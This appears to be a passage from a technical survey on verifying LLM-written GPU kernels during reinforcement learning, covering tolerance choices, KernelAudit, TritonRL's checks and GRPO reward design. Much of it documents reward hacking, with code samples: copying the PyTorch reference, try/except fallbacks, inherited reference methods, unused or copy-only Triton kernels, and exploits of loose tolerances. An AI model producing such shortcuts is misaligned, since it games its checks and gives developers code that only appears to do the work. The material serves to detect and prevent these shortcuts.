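Of the 2,638 kernels, 62.1% had at least one violation. The paper counts 1,043 kernels, or 39.5%, as broken however loosely atol and rtol are set, because they mishandled NaNs or infinities, gave different outputs on repeated runs, reused the memory of an earlier output, caused a GPU error or failed to run. The set has no separate record of correctness, so "accepted" means that the original system had recorded a speedup for the kernel.

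The researchers then ran a copy of KernelBench's original test on the same kernels. It accepted 1,487 kernels that the verifier rejected and rejected only 14 that the verifier accepted. This imbalance does not establish that the 1,487 kernels are bad, because a verifier that was merely stricter would also produce it. A stricter test rejects more kernels and rarely accepts one that the looser test rejects. The researchers are therefore wrong to argue that a merely stricter test would disagree in both directions.

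Other results support the verifier more strongly. When the researchers tightened the fp32 tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001, the number of disputed kernels fell only from 1,487 to 1,263, so most of the gap comes from conditions that the standard test never tries. The verifier also rejected 19 deliberately broken kernels and passed 7 that the researchers had written and checked separately, although they had used 6 of those 7 to set its thresholds. Of the 31 disputed kernels they inspected by hand, they judged 16 broken outright, 8 wrong only under a tighter tolerance, and 7 out of scope, so the count of disputed kernels probably includes some that a reasonable user would accept.

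### Violations that may never matter

Many of these violations might never affect anyone, especially those in the largest category. Of the 1,043 kernels that are broken regardless of the tolerance chosen, 868 mishandle NaNs or infinities, which a working finished model may never produce. Without that gate, the share broken regardless of tolerance falls from 39.5% to 8.7%, or 229 kernels, and the share with any violation falls from 62.1% to 42.9%.

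NaNs matter more while someone is developing or training a neural network, because they show that an earlier step has gone wrong. The researchers noticed two such bugs in their own kernels, one from an overflowing exponent and one from a state that grew without limit, because the kernels passed the NaNs on. A kernel that turned them into ordinary numbers would have hidden the fault and corrupted the training run. Preserving NaNs often takes little extra work. A ReLU written as `x < 0 ? 0 : x` does so, unlike the version with `fmaxf`.

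Other violations depend on what the task asked for. The verifier also tested 213 kernels from Sakana AI's archive, and every one failed at least one gate, mostly because the kernels supported only fp32 by design. Without the precision gates, 20.2% still failed, nearly all at shapes other than the one they were written for. Only one kernel gave wrong values on varied inputs. So most of these kernels computed the right function at their intended shape, regardless of how the exploit affected Sakana AI's results.

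A kernel can run faster if it supports only one shape. Zhang and colleagues describe a kernel by GPT-5.5 with a loop fixed at 64 channels, which lets the compiler unroll the loop and keep the intermediate values in the fastest storage. The kernel ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues therefore vary the values in their hidden tests but keep the shapes fixed.

One of the kernels they classify as a genuine hack is a valid optimization unless the task requires correct NaNs. It fills the output with zeros, then computes a running product along each row and stops once the product reaches exactly zero. Any finite number times zero is zero, so the result is correct for every finite input and differs from PyTorch's only if a NaN or infinity comes later in the row. The kernel's 4.3-fold speedup depends on the test inputs, whose products shrink to zero within about 150 of the 32,768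 steps.

A builder has to decide which shapes, number formats and special values a kernel must support, and list them in the prompt. Otherwise the reward penalizes the model for failing to meet requirements that the prompt left out.

### KernelAudit and the price of a tight tolerance

KernelAudit (Li and colleagues, November 2026) evaluates six existing validators, the parts of an oracle that accept or reject a kernel. It compares their verdicts on 716 kernels from seven collections with those of its own, more thorough audit, which checks whether the output is correct, whether the kernel calls forbidden libraries and whether the timing is genuine.

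For correct output, the audit sets the tolerance separately for each task and input. It runs the reference in fp32 and again in 64-bit floating point (fp64), and uses the difference between the two to estimate how sensitive the computation is to rounding. It then accepts an element if |k − r| ≤ a + ρ × |r|, with

a = the larger of 10⁻⁸ and 4 × e_abs

ρ = the larger of 10⁻⁵ and 4 × e_rel

Here e_abs and e_rel are the 99th percentiles of the absolute and relative differences between the fp32 and fp64 outputs. If e_abs is 5 × 10⁻⁶ and e_rel is 2 × 10⁻⁶, then a is 2 × 10⁻⁵ and ρ is 10⁻⁵. For a reference value of 2, the allowed difference is 0.00004, which is 750 times tighter than the 0.03 in the earlier example. If 4 × e_rel exceeds 0.001, the audit leaves the comparison undecided because the tolerance would be too loose.

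The audit was conclusive for 569 kernels, of which 172 passed and 397 failed. Among these 569, between 51.7% and 66.9% of the kernels each validator accepted were false accepts, meaning they failed the audit. Each validator also rejected between 9 and 21 of the 172 kernels that passed, a false-reject rate of 5.2% to 12.2%.

Most of the false accepts involve library calls, which the next section covers. The table uses the two largest collections, with 364 decided kernels, to isolate the effect of the output test. Its last column is calculated from the published counts.

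| Validator | Tolerance for fp32 | Accepted kernels with evidence of wrong output | Good kernels rejected, out of 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelGYM | 0.01 | 9.1% | 0 |
| CUDA Agent | 0.01 | 8.4% | 2 |
| DeepReinforce | 0.01 | 10.1% | 2 |
| MusaCoder | 0.01 | 8.7% | 2 |
| KernelBench | 0.0001 | 4.1% | 8 |
| robust-kbench | 0.00001 | 4.0% | 12 |

The share of accepted outputs that are wrong is about half as large for the validators with a tolerance of 0.0001 or less as for those with a tolerance of 0.01. Tightening the tolerance from 0.0001 to 0.00001 barely lowers that share and rejects more good kernels. The validators also differ in other ways, and Li and colleagues had to rebuild two of them from published descriptions, so tolerance may not explain the whole pattern.

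Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues tightened their tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001, GPT-5.5's share of correct Level 1 tasks fell from 99% to 83%. They attribute this mainly to large sums, where a valid change in the order of addition can produce an error close to 0.0001. Fitting a tolerance to each operation reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* summarizes an experiment by Sarkar in which fitted tolerances raised the detection of deliberately broken kernels from 73.2% to 82.4%, but wrongly rejected 20 of 1,882 correct ones. The fixed tolerance had rejected none of the correct kernels.

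Li and colleagues' audit makes mistakes too. Two people independently reviewed 120 of the kernels without seeing its verdicts. Based on their labels, weighted to represent the full set, the audit fails an estimated 96% of the defective kernels it decides (those that break some rule) but passes only 63% of the clean ones. Part of the disagreement arises because the reviewers allowed openly declared library calls, which the audit forbids. By the reviewers' labels, 44% to 52% of the kernels that validators accepted in the two largest collections were defective, compared with 56% to 71% by the audit's count.

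### What each error teaches

A test error makes training reinforce a wrong kernel (a false accept) or penalize a correct one (a false reject), and it also changes the advantages of the other rollouts in the group. In the first section's group of eight, with two correct kernels and a pass-or-fail reward, each correct kernel should get an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

- If the oracle also accepts one wrong kernel, that kernel gets +1.29, and the two correct ones drop to +1.29.
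- If it rejects one of the two correct kernels, that kernel gets −0.38, and the other rises to +2.65.

A reward for speed makes a false accept much worse. Suppose the group contains a shortcut like the ReLU kernel, two correct kernels that match the reference's speed and five failures. With Baronio and colleagues' formula of 0.3 plus the speedup, the shortcut scores 374.3, the correct kernels 1.3 each and the failures 0. The advantages are +2.65 for the shortcut, −0.37 for each correct kernel and −0.38 for each failure. Training would push the model away from correct code almost as strongly as from code that doesn't work.

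The two errors also have different effects as training continues. If the test passes a shortcut, training reinforces it, so it appears in more rollouts at the next step and earns more reward. An occasional false reject does less lasting harm, because similar correct code usually passes in other rollouts. Consistent false rejects are more serious. If the tolerance is too tight for parallel sums, the model may learn to write slower kernels that add in PyTorch's order, or may never earn a reward on those tasks. These effects follow from the GRPO formula. Both audits examined finished kernels, so they do not measure how much a better output test would improve a trained model.

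### Choices for the builder

New input values take the least extra compute of the possible additions, because the kernel usually doesn't need to be recompiled. They catch the ReLU shortcut and the unstable variance formula. Because the reward depends on which kernels pass, the model could eventually learn to satisfy a fixed set of transformations even if it never sees them. Drawing from several distributions at random, as KernelBench v0.1 optionally does, makes this harder. The oracle must first check that the reference gives usable results. Zhang and colleagues had to drop 2 of their 1,000 combinations of task and input set because the reference did not.

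Testing on random input shapes catches missing masks and other indexing errors, but it also penalizes kernels that are legitimately specialized for particular shapes. Some reference implementations accept only certain shapes because their weight sizes fix the input's dimensions. A builder who wants general kernels can state a range of shapes in the prompt, test each kernel on a few shapes from that range, and time it on only one of them.

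Comparing outputs from repeated runs catches uninitialized memory, leftover state and threads that interfere with one another. An oracle that times kernels already runs each one many times, so it can keep some of those outputs and compare them. Wafer's system used to discard them but now requires repeated outputs to match bit for bit. This catches the softmax kernel, whose garbage output would again pass a comparison with an absolute tolerance of 0.001. Requiring an exact match can also reject correct kernels, because threads that add to a shared total in whatever order they finish can change the last digits from run to run.

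A higher-precision reference allows a tight tolerance where the computation is stable and a looser one where it isn't. It needs about twice the memory and runs slowly on many GPUs, and some operations aren't available at higher precision. The oracle can compute it once per task and input, then reuse it for every kernel in the group. Checking against the reference also leaves some cases undecided, and the training program has to mask these or send them to another test. Across all its checks, Li and colleagues' audit left 20.5% of kernels undecided, and about 40% of those appear to have had defects, based on the human labels.

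Li and colleagues indicate only roughly how long the checks take in total. In logs covering 46 tasks, the median time between saved results was about 7.5 minutes for the full audit, including its library and timing checks, and 77 seconds for the weaker validators. Running the full audit on every rollout would hardly be practical in a training run with hundreds of thousands of evaluations. But only kernels that pass the ordinary test need the stricter one, and few do early in training.

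## Testing whether the kernel does the work

A program can return the right output without its kernel computing it. A KernelBench-style prompt contains a working PyTorch program, so the easiest way to match the reference is to run it. The oracle then compares PyTorch with PyTorch, so even a perfect output test accepts the result. Handing the computation to an existing library is called delegation. Library calls account for most of the false accepts that KernelAudit found.

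### How a program avoids the work

Baronio and colleagues saw three simple versions while training a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Condensed, for a task that asks for a ReLU kernel, they look like this:

```
# 1. Copy the reference
class ModelNew(nn.Module):
    def forward(self, x):
        return torch.nn.functional.relu(x)

# 2. Fall back on PyTorch when the kernel fails
class ModelNew(nn.Module):
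    def forward(self, x):
        try:
            return my_cuda_relu(x)
        except Exception:
            return torch.nn.functional.relu(x)

# 3. Inherit the reference's method
class ModelNew(Model):
    pass
```

The first program has no kernel. The second has one, but if it crashes or doesn't compile, PyTorch computes the answer instead. In the third, `ModelNew` inherits its computation from `Model`, the reference class. The program that Baronio and colleagues print also defines a class with a CUDA implementation, then defines a second class with the same name that inherits from the reference, and Python keeps only the second.

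All three run at about the reference's speed, so without a check they would earn 1.3 under Baronio and colleagues' formula. A genuine kernel at half that speed earns 0.8. With six failures in the group, as in the first section's example, training would push the model nearly twice as hard towards copying as towards writing the genuine kernel.

If the oracle insists on a custom kernel, the model can add one that does nothing useful. It may define a kernel and never call it, or call it only after PyTorch has finished. Woo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TritonRL*, an 8-billion-parameter model for writing Triton, illustrate the second case with a matrix multiplication:

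```
def forward(self, x, y):
    z = x @ y               # PyTorch multiplies
    return triton_copy(z)   # Triton copies the result
```

Another of their examples, from an existing model, is a 3D convolution. PyTorch's own layer computes the convolution, and a Triton kernel adds a bias to the result if the layer has one. By default it has none, so the kernel never runs. If there were a bias, the PyTorch layer would already have added it, and the kernel would add it again.

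A kernel that only copies its input can sometimes pass, even when PyTorch does none of the computation. In Woo and colleagues' third example, the task is group normalization, which shifts and scales each group of numbers to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The kernel loads each number, squares it, discards the square and stores the original. A comment marks where the "Actual GroupNorm logic would go". If the test draws its inputs from a standard normal distribution, they already have a mean near 0 and a variance near 1. For a group of 500,000 numbers, the correct output typically differs from the input by a few thousandths, well within KernelBench's original tolerance of 0.01.

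Models can also learn delegation from examples. The compiler that produced KernelBook's Triton code often calls a library for the expensive operation and generates a kernel only for the rest. Woo and colleagues show a KernelBook example in which a library performs the convolution and Triton adds the bias. KernelLLM, a model trained to imitate KernelBook's code without reinforcement learning, produced a kernel that met Woo and colleagues' rules on only 42% of KernelBench's Level 1 tasks, with ten attempts at each.

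### Searching the source code

The weakest check looks for a required marker, such as `@triton.jit`, the line that turns a Python function into a Triton kernel. TritonRL's verifier uses this check as its first layer. It catches plain copies of the reference, but a model can pass it by writing a kernel that its code never calls.

Banning library calls is stronger, because it targets delegation itself. Baronio and colleagues gave a reward of 0 to any program containing `torch.nn` or `torch.nn.functional`, which catches copied references. They also gave 0 to programs containing `try` or `except`, to stop the fallback, or `pass`, to stop the inherited method. They later extended the ban to all PyTorch functional operators, after a stronger model began to leave the computationally heavy part of a task in PyTorch (see the section on speed). The ban needs exceptions because solutions normally store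 their weights in `torch.nn.Parameter`, so the prompt allows parameters, containers and initialization functions.

A ban on PyTorch operations has to cover every way of calling them. `torch.relu(x)`, `x.relu()` and `x @ y` do not mention `torch.nn`, and the C++ part of a CUDA program can call PyTorch's C++ functions. A class can also inherit from the reference without using `pass`, for example if its body contains only a docstring. A plain text search for "pass" would also wrongly reject a legitimate kernel with a comment about its "second pass over the data".

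Parsing the program avoids the last problem because a parser can distinguish comments from code. TritonRL's second layer includes a rule-based check that flags PyTorch modules and looks for calls to the Triton kernels. But a call in the source does not guarantee that the kernel runs. For example, the convolution program above calls its bias kernel inside a branch that the default settings never reach.

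### Recording what runs

An oracle can settle that question by running the program and counting kernel launches. Yang and colleagues attach code to Triton's launch function to count completed launches. Compiling a kernel or preparing a launch without completing it does not count. The convolution program fails this check, as does any program with an unused kernel.

The number of kernel launches can depend on the conditions of the run. A PyTorch module has a flag for training or evaluation mode, because some operations, such as dropout, behave differently in each. A program can read this flag, launch its kernel in one mode and call PyTorch in the other. KernelGYM, the environment that Liu, Xu and colleagues built for DR. KERNEL, therefore checks for launches in both modes. A program can do the same with any other condition that differs between the launch check and the timed run, such as the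 input's shape, so it is safest to count launches during the runs that the oracle tests and times.

A launch count shows that a kernel ran, but not what it contributed. A program that multiplies the matrices in PyTorch and then runs `triton_copy` passes because it completes one kernel launch. To catch it, the oracle also needs a record of the PyTorch operations that ran, which MooreEval keeps. The record shows both `torch.matmul(x, y)` and `x @ y` as a matrix multiplication. This check also needs a list of allowed operations, because legitimate programs use PyTorch to allocate memory and reshape arrays.

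Even with both records, the oracle would accept the group normalization program, which launches a Triton kernel and leaves no forbidden computation in PyTorch. Yang and colleagues found the same shortcut when their first reward for kernels required only a correct output and a Triton kernel. The model learned to launch kernels that copied their input, and also to delegate the computation behind a Triton wrapper. They then added a source check that flags any kernel that stores the values it loaded unchanged.

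This identity check also has gaps. It misses a kernel that adds 0 or multiplies by 1 before storing each value, even though the effect is the same as a copy. It can also flag legitimate kernels that only move data, such as a transpose, which writes every value unchanged to a new position. The check must therefore compare addresses as well as values, or apply only to tasks that require arithmetic.

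### A language model as judge

Deciding whether a kernel implements group normalization requires some understanding of group normalization. Woo and colleagues therefore complete their second layer with a judge, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, a language model with about thirty times as many parameters as the one they train. It reads the generated program and decides whether it breaks any of five rules:

1. All core computation must be in Triton, with no part delegated to high-level PyTorch functions.
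2. The kernel must do more than copy its input, add 0 or multiply by 1.
3. The kernel must not leave out a required step, such as the mean and variance in layer normalization.
4. The operation must be one that a custom kernel could plausibly speed up.
5. The kernel must make use of the GPU's parallelism.

The first three rules test whether the kernel does the computation, and the last two test whether it is worth using. A correct kernel that doesn't cheat can therefore still fail the last two.

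The two layers combine by multiplication:

valid = syntax × functionality

correctness reward = valid × correct

speed reward = valid × min(speedup, 2)

Syntax, functionality and correctness are each scored 0 or 1, and the speedup of an incorrect kernel counts as 0. A program that fails either the syntax or the functionality check therefore gets 0 for both rewards, however fast it runs.

### What the verifier changed in TritonRL

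Woo and colleagues scored several finished models on KernelBench with and without the functionality check. The table gives the percentage of tasks for which at least one of ten attempts was correct. Both TritonRL models started as Qwen3-8B and were first trained on examples written by a larger model.

| Model | Level 1, without check | Level 1, with check | Level 2, without check | Level 2, with check |
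|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 25 | 23 | 56 | 0 |
| AutoTriton | 87 | 57 | 94 | 1 |
| Warm start on DeepSeek-R1's examples | 60 | 54 | 67 | 13 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 81 | 78 | 77 | 23 |
| Warm start on GPT-OSS-120B's examples | 73 | 64 | 25 | 13 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 78 | 76 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 | 69 | 79 | 14 |

AutoTriton is another 8-billion-parameter Triton model. Its training rewarded correct output and used fixed rules to check Triton syntax. Its Level 1 score drops 30 points when the functionality check is on, while the scores of the two TritonRL models drop 3 and 2 points. Woo and colleagues conclude that their model learned to write genuine kernels because of their verifier.

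The Level 2 results support this conclusion less well. The TritonRL model that started from DeepSeek-R1's examples falls from 77% to 23%, a loss of 54 points, the same as before reinforcement learning. The version that started from GPT-OSS-120B's examples loses 7 points, down from 12 before reinforcement learning. The choice of teacher therefore affected delegation on Level 2 much more than reinforcement learning did. One likely reason is that both models used only Level 1 tasks for reinforcement learning.

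The verifier looks better in the results for single attempts. On Level 1, reinforcement learning raised the share of tasks with a valid first attempt from 75% to 88% after one warm start and from 43% to 69% after the other. On Level 2, the share rose from 22% to 28% and from 41% to 49%. The models learned to delegate less often, though more slowly on tasks they had not trained on.

None of these comparisons isolates the verifier's effect on training. The February 2026 preprint of *TritonRL* doesn't include two runs that differ only in whether the reward includes the functionality check. Its ablations keep the verifier on and vary other things. In one set, Woo and colleagues applied the speed reward to the tokens of the model's plan and the correctness reward to the tokens of its code. The resulting model solved 78% of Level 1 tasks, compared with 65% to 75% for models trained with six ways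 of mixing the two rewards and applying them to all tokens. Each figure comes from a single training run.

The closest thing to a control is a comparison of two training methods applied to the same model, Seed-Coder-8B-Reasoning. Before either was applied, the model wrote at least one valid kernel in ten attempts for 49% of Level 2 tasks. The share was 11% after AutoTriton's training and 86% after training with Woo and colleagues' method. The fall to 11% fits the idea that models learn to delegate when the reward has no functionality check. The rise to 86% is harder to attribute to the reward, because Woo and colleagues' method includes a warm start on examples from GPT-OSS-120B, and that step alone brought Qwen3-8B to 88%.

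### Why a detected shortcut earns nothing

After detecting a shortcut, the trainers have to decide what to pay for it. Yang and colleagues use these rewards for kernels:

- 1.0 for a correct kernel that runs more than 1.05 times as fast as the reference
- 0.5 for any other correct kernel
- 0.2 for a kernel that compiles but gives wrong output
- 0.05 for one that fails to compile
- 0 for a detected shortcut

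Yang and colleagues rank a working program that uses the shortcut below one that does not compile. They reject subtracting a penalty from the shortcut's score because the model could still learn a penalized shortcut. They do not report an experiment testing this, but the GRPO formula shows how it can happen.

Suppose a group of eight contains one shortcut with correct output, two kernels that compile but give wrong output, and five that fail to compile. Without a gate, the shortcut gets a reward of 0.5. The table shows the advantages for different penalties, calculated with the population standard deviation as in the first section.

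| Shortcut's score | Shortcut's advantage | Each wrong kernel | Each compilation failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no penalty) | +2.39 | +0.38 | −0.63 |
| 0.25 (half removed) | +1.68 | +1.07 | −0.76 |
| 0.1 (four fifths removed) | +0.10 | +1.67 | −0.69 |
| 0 (gate) | −1.15 | +1.69 | −0.44 |

If the shortcut loses half its reward, it is still the best rollout in the group, and training pushes the model towards it more strongly than towards a genuine attempt that compiled. Even if it loses four fifths, it stays slightly above the group's average of only 0.094. A penalty discourages a shortcut only if it brings the shortcut's score below the group's average, which is lowest early in training or on hard tasks, where the model has few other ways to earn reward.

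Giving detected shortcuts a score of 0 solves this for any mix of rollouts, because the lowest score in a group is never above the group's average. If all eight rollouts are detected shortcuts, their scores are equal, so there is no update.

Baronio and colleagues and Woo and colleagues also give detected shortcuts a reward of 0, but they give other failures 0 as well. If a group contains only shortcuts and failures, all the advantages are zero, so training does not discourage the shortcuts. Under Yang and colleagues' rewards, one detected shortcut in a group with seven compilation failures gets an advantage of −2.65. The drawback is that the seven failures get +0.38 each, so the update makes code that doesn't compile slightly more likely.

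If a gate fails to detect a shortcut, that shortcut earns the full reward of 0.5 or 1.0. A later section covers how such shortcuts spread during training.

### Deciding what counts as the model's own work

Yang and colleagues first applied their ban on delegation to every kernel task, and it rejected good solutions. Some of their tasks require the whole computation to run in generated Triton kernels, but KernelBench lets the model choose which operations to replace. A program that keeps PyTorch's convolution and fuses the operations after it into one kernel is a legitimate KernelBench solution, and often a sensible one, because experts wrote the convolution. Such programs scored 0 under the ban even when they were faster than the reference.

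A mistaken rejection is harmful when the gate assigns the lowest available score. Suppose the rollout with correct output in the last example was a genuine partial replacement with a speedup of 1.2. It should have received a reward of 1.0 and an advantage of +2.59, but the gate would give it −1.15. Training would then push the model away from the only useful program in the group.

The repaired oracle's rule depends on the type of task. For single-operation tasks, a Triton launch must complete, and delegation or an identity kernel invalidates the result. For tasks that replace a whole PyTorch model, operators outside the replaced part may stay in PyTorch, and the speedup over the reference separately measures the program's value. The whole-model rule still allows lazy optimization, in which the model being trained writes a genuine kernel for a trivial operation and receives a reward of 0.5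 for a correct program, so the reward for speed has to address this.

Baronio and colleagues chose the stricter rule for KernelBench tasks. Their prompt forbids `torch.nn` apart from the exceptions above, so the model has to write its own convolutions, which are hard to make fast. Their trained model still beat PyTorch on a task that combines a 3D convolution with three operations that need little computation. It wrote a single fused kernel and, over seven rounds of feedback, improved the kernel's speed from 1.06 to 1.93 times PyTorch's.

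Either rule can work if the prompt and the oracle are consistent, but TritonRL's prompt and judge are not fully consistent. Woo and colleagues' evaluation prompt allows the model to replace some operators and "leave others unchanged", while the judge's first rule forbids delegating any part of the core computation. The conflict rarely matters on Level 1, because each task is a single operation, but on Level 2 a model can follow the prompt and still fail the judge's check.

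On Level 2, the check lowers DeepSeek-R1's score from 79% to 14% and Qwen3-8B's from 56% to 0%, although neither model had been trained against this benchmark's tests. Many of their rejected programs may be partial replacements that the prompt allowed. The scores with the check measure how often a model writes the whole computation in Triton, and the drop in score is an upper limit on cheating.

The strict rule can reject a program even when its kernel does much of the computation. In one example from TritonRL's training, the task was a graph neural network layer, which needs three matrix multiplications. The model wrote a Triton kernel for matrix multiplication with a bias and used it for two of them, but called PyTorch's `torch.bmm` for the third. Woo and colleagues class the program as invalid. It did fall short of the training instruction to replace "as many PyTorch operators as possible",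 but its kernel performed matrix multiplications, unlike one that only copies data.

People disagree about this boundary too, as KernelAudit's reviewers did with its audit. A builder can avoid this by listing in the prompt which operations must run in the model's own kernels and which PyTorch functions the model may keep, then generating the oracle's ban from the same list.

### Judges and execution records compared

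Liu, Xu and colleagues criticize TritonRL's reliance on a language-model judge, and their own system checks execution instead. An execution record shows whether a kernel launch completed, and repeating the run should give the same result. Recording this adds little computation because the oracle has to execute the program anyway. A judge's verdict can depend on the wording of its rules, and misleading comments or function names in the program might influence it. Judging also requires running a large model on many thousands of programs.

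Woo and colleagues compared their judge's verdicts with those of Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model that played no part in the training, and found 2.0% false positives and 2.0% false negatives. They also compared the verdicts with those of human experts and report single-digit error rates. This second comparison covers only 22 kernels, so a single mistake changes the error rate by at least 4.5 percentage points.

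The second test addresses the more serious worry that a model trained against a judge will learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. If TritonRL had learned to write programs that only Qwen3-235B-Instruct accepts, its score should drop under a different judge. Woo and colleagues re-evaluated all the models on Level 1 with Opus 4.5 as the judge. Correctness scores changed by only 1 to 3 points, and TritonRL kept its lead over AutoTriton and Qwen3-8B. This is good evidence that TritonRL did not exploit its judge on Level 1, unless the two judges make the same mistakes. The test did not cover Level 2, where delegation is more common and harder to define.

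A 2% error rate also matters more when genuine solutions are rare. The TritonRL model that started from DeepSeek-R1's examples wrote a valid program in 28% of single attempts at Level 2 tasks, and a program that was both valid and correct in 2%. Out of 1,000 attempts, 720 would be invalid and 20 would be genuine solutions. If half of the invalid programs returned the right output and the judge missed 2% of those, it would pass about 7 shortcuts, which would make up about a quarter of the rewarded programs.

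The execution-based checks would filter out most of these shortcuts before the judge runs. If a task requires all the computation to run in Triton, the record of PyTorch operations is enough to identify delegation. The judge is more useful for the remaining cases, such as a kernel that omits the variance from a normalization or multiplies its input by 1. It can run last, and only on programs that pass every other check, because a program that fails the output test or an execution check earns no correctness or speed reward regardless of the judge's result.

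## Starting from a model that almost always fails

With a pass-or-fail reward, GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every rollout fails, however accurate the oracle is. The same is true when every rollout passes, but at the start of training on kernels, groups where every rollout fails are usually far more common.

### How often a group gives no signal

Suppose each rollout passes with probability p, independently of the others. All G rollouts in a group pass with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so

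P(no signal) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

The AMDKernelVault paper (Liu et al., AMD) applies this formula to a model that succeeds 6% of the time, with groups of eight. The first term is negligible and the second is 0.94⁸, or about 61% (the paper prints 60.6%). In a batch of 64 tasks, only about 25 would contribute to the update, but the 312 kernels for the other 39 would still have to be written and tested.

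If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 1/2 gives n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − p), rounded up, as the number of attempts needed for an even chance of at least one success.

| Success rate p | No signal, G = 8 | No signal, G = 16 | No signal, G = 64 | Attempts for an even chance of one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
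| 0.1% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 93.8% | 693 |
| 1% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 52.6% | 69 |
| 6% | 61.0% | 37.2% | 1.9% | 12 |
| 15% | 27.2% | 7.4% | under 0.1% | 5 |
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 1 |
| 90% | 43.0% | 18.5% | 0.1% | 1 |

These figures assume that every task is equally hard. An average of 6% could also mean that the model succeeds 60% of the time on a tenth of the tasks and never on the rest. In that case about 90% of groups of eight give no signal, and larger groups barely help. Real models also succeed more often on some tasks than on others. Baronio and colleagues trained Kevin from QwQ-32B. On their test tasks, before that training, QwQ-32B produced a correct kernel in 11% of its trajectories, each a run of up to eight successive attempts. If every task had the same 11% rate, sixteen trajectories per task would solve 84% of the tasks at least once, but they solved only 56%.

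When each kernel has a p = 6% chance of passing, about four in five of the groups of eight that give any training signal contain exactly one passing kernel. If that kernel uses a shortcut, training on the group reinforces only the shortcut.

All the remedies below keep the reward function as it is. They raise p, choose tasks with a more useful p, or change how the training program samples and compares rollouts.

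### Warm start

A warm start is supervised training on worked examples before reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B two passes over their Triton examples, many of which include a written plan for dividing the data, masking the edges and laying out memory. They then ran reinforcement learning with groups of eight. The table shows the share of correct kernels on TritonBench-G, a benchmark of 184 Triton tasks, when the model had three rounds of attempts and feedback per task.

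| | Without reinforcement learning | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Without warm start | 4.9% | 8.5% |
| With warm start | 10.3% | 33.2% |

Reinforcement learning alone adds 3.6 points and the warm start alone adds 5.4, but the two together add 28.3. The all-fail problem would lead us to expect this, because the warm start supplies the first successes and reinforcement learning then makes them more frequent. The warm start was still needed even though the reward in these runs gave some credit for compiling.

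The size of the effect is harder to check against the formula because the reported initial success rates differ. When discussing this experiment, Liu and colleagues put the initial rate at about 15% and the rate after the warm start at about 51%. With groups of eight, that increase would cut the share of groups without a signal from 27% to under 1%. Elsewhere they give the initial rate as 6%, and on TritonBench-G itself the untrained model got 0.0% of first attempts right. These figures may refer to different tasks or definitions of success.

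The same project's HIP results show that more frequent successes do not guarantee a large gain from reinforcement learning. On 200 KernelBench tasks, the warm start raised correctness from 14.5% to 31.5%, and reinforcement learning added only 2.5 points, reaching 34.0%. This may be partly because the HIP model trained on single attempts without feedback. The trained model also did worse with less data, reaching 17.5% with a tenth of the examples and 23.0% with half.

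A warm start can also make the model worse at first. In *SLAI T-Rex-V2*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger model to write programs for operations research problems such as routing and scheduling. A short warm start on 1,410 examples lowered its single-attempt accuracy on hard problems from 26.9% to 18.8%. After reinforcement learning, the model reached 35.9%, compared with 33.9% without the warm start. The difference was larger with eight attempts per problem (51.6% compared with 44.1%). The two runs followed different training schedules, so the warm start may not explain the whole difference.

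Models also learn the faults in their warm-start examples. Woo and colleagues' TritonRL models delegated more or less often depending on which larger model had written their examples, and most of the examples published with DR. KERNEL failed the twelve-gate verifier. A builder should therefore run warm-start examples through the same oracle that will later supply the reward.

### A stronger starting model

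Baronio and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model copied the reference and never learned the task, so they switched to QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that already wrote enough correct kernels to learn from.

Tehrani and colleagues chose GPT-5 for the same reason. They had tried Qwen models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, but the reward soon stopped rising, which they took to mean that these models could solve only a limited set of tasks. GPT-5 already solved 43.7% of their test tasks on the first attempt. If that rate applied to every training task, only about 1% of groups of eight attempts would give no signal.

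One team collected PyTorch programs from public repositories and removed near-copies of KernelBench tasks, which left 11,363 usable tasks. A language model rated each task's difficulty on a six-level scale. The team dropped the three easiest levels, along with any task whose reference program took less than 1 millisecond or more than 1 second to run, and drew training sets of 100 and 1,000 tasks from the rest. Discarding easy tasks suits a model that solves nearly half of a broad benchmark before training, but it would be a bad idea for a model that rarely succeeds.

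The test set was an extended KernelBench with 264 tasks. Training raised first-attempt correctness to 77.0% and increased the share of tasks on which the kernel beat PyTorch's compiler from 14.8% to 21.8%. The geometric mean speedup over the compiler rose from 0.73 to 0.81, so the typical correct kernel was still slower than the compiler's. Tehrani and colleagues attribute the small gain in speed partly to their reward, which put little weight on speed, and partly to the newly solved tasks, which tend to be harder to speed up. With two rounds of refinement after the first attempt, correctness reached 83.7%.

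A model's success rate on the training tasks, measured with the training oracle, is a better guide to whether training will work than its size. Parameter count alone does not predict the outcome, since a 32-billion-parameter model learned in one of these projects and stalled in the other, while the 8-billion-parameter models of TritonRL and AMDKernelVault learned after a warm start. A larger model also adds compute to every rollout, whereas a warm start takes extra compute only once.

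### Easier tasks first

A model with a success rate near zero on hard tasks may do well enough on easy ones to start learning. A curriculum orders the tasks to exploit this. Liu and colleagues trained their Triton model in three phases:

1. 5,300 tasks, each a standalone kernel with a single function.
2. 16,500 tasks, mixing some of the easy ones with fused operations and medium-difficulty code spread over several files.
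3. 4,000 tasks, mostly the harder ones.

As training went on, they removed easy tasks as well as adding harder ones, to keep the model from overfitting to the easy ones. They did not test this curriculum against a random order, but their results by difficulty show that skill can spread to tasks the model could not previously solve. After the warm start, the model solved 6 of the 65 TritonBench-G tasks at the third of five difficulty levels and none of the 84 at the fourth. After reinforcement learning, it solved 28 at the third level and 13 at the fourth, but still none of the five hardest tasks.

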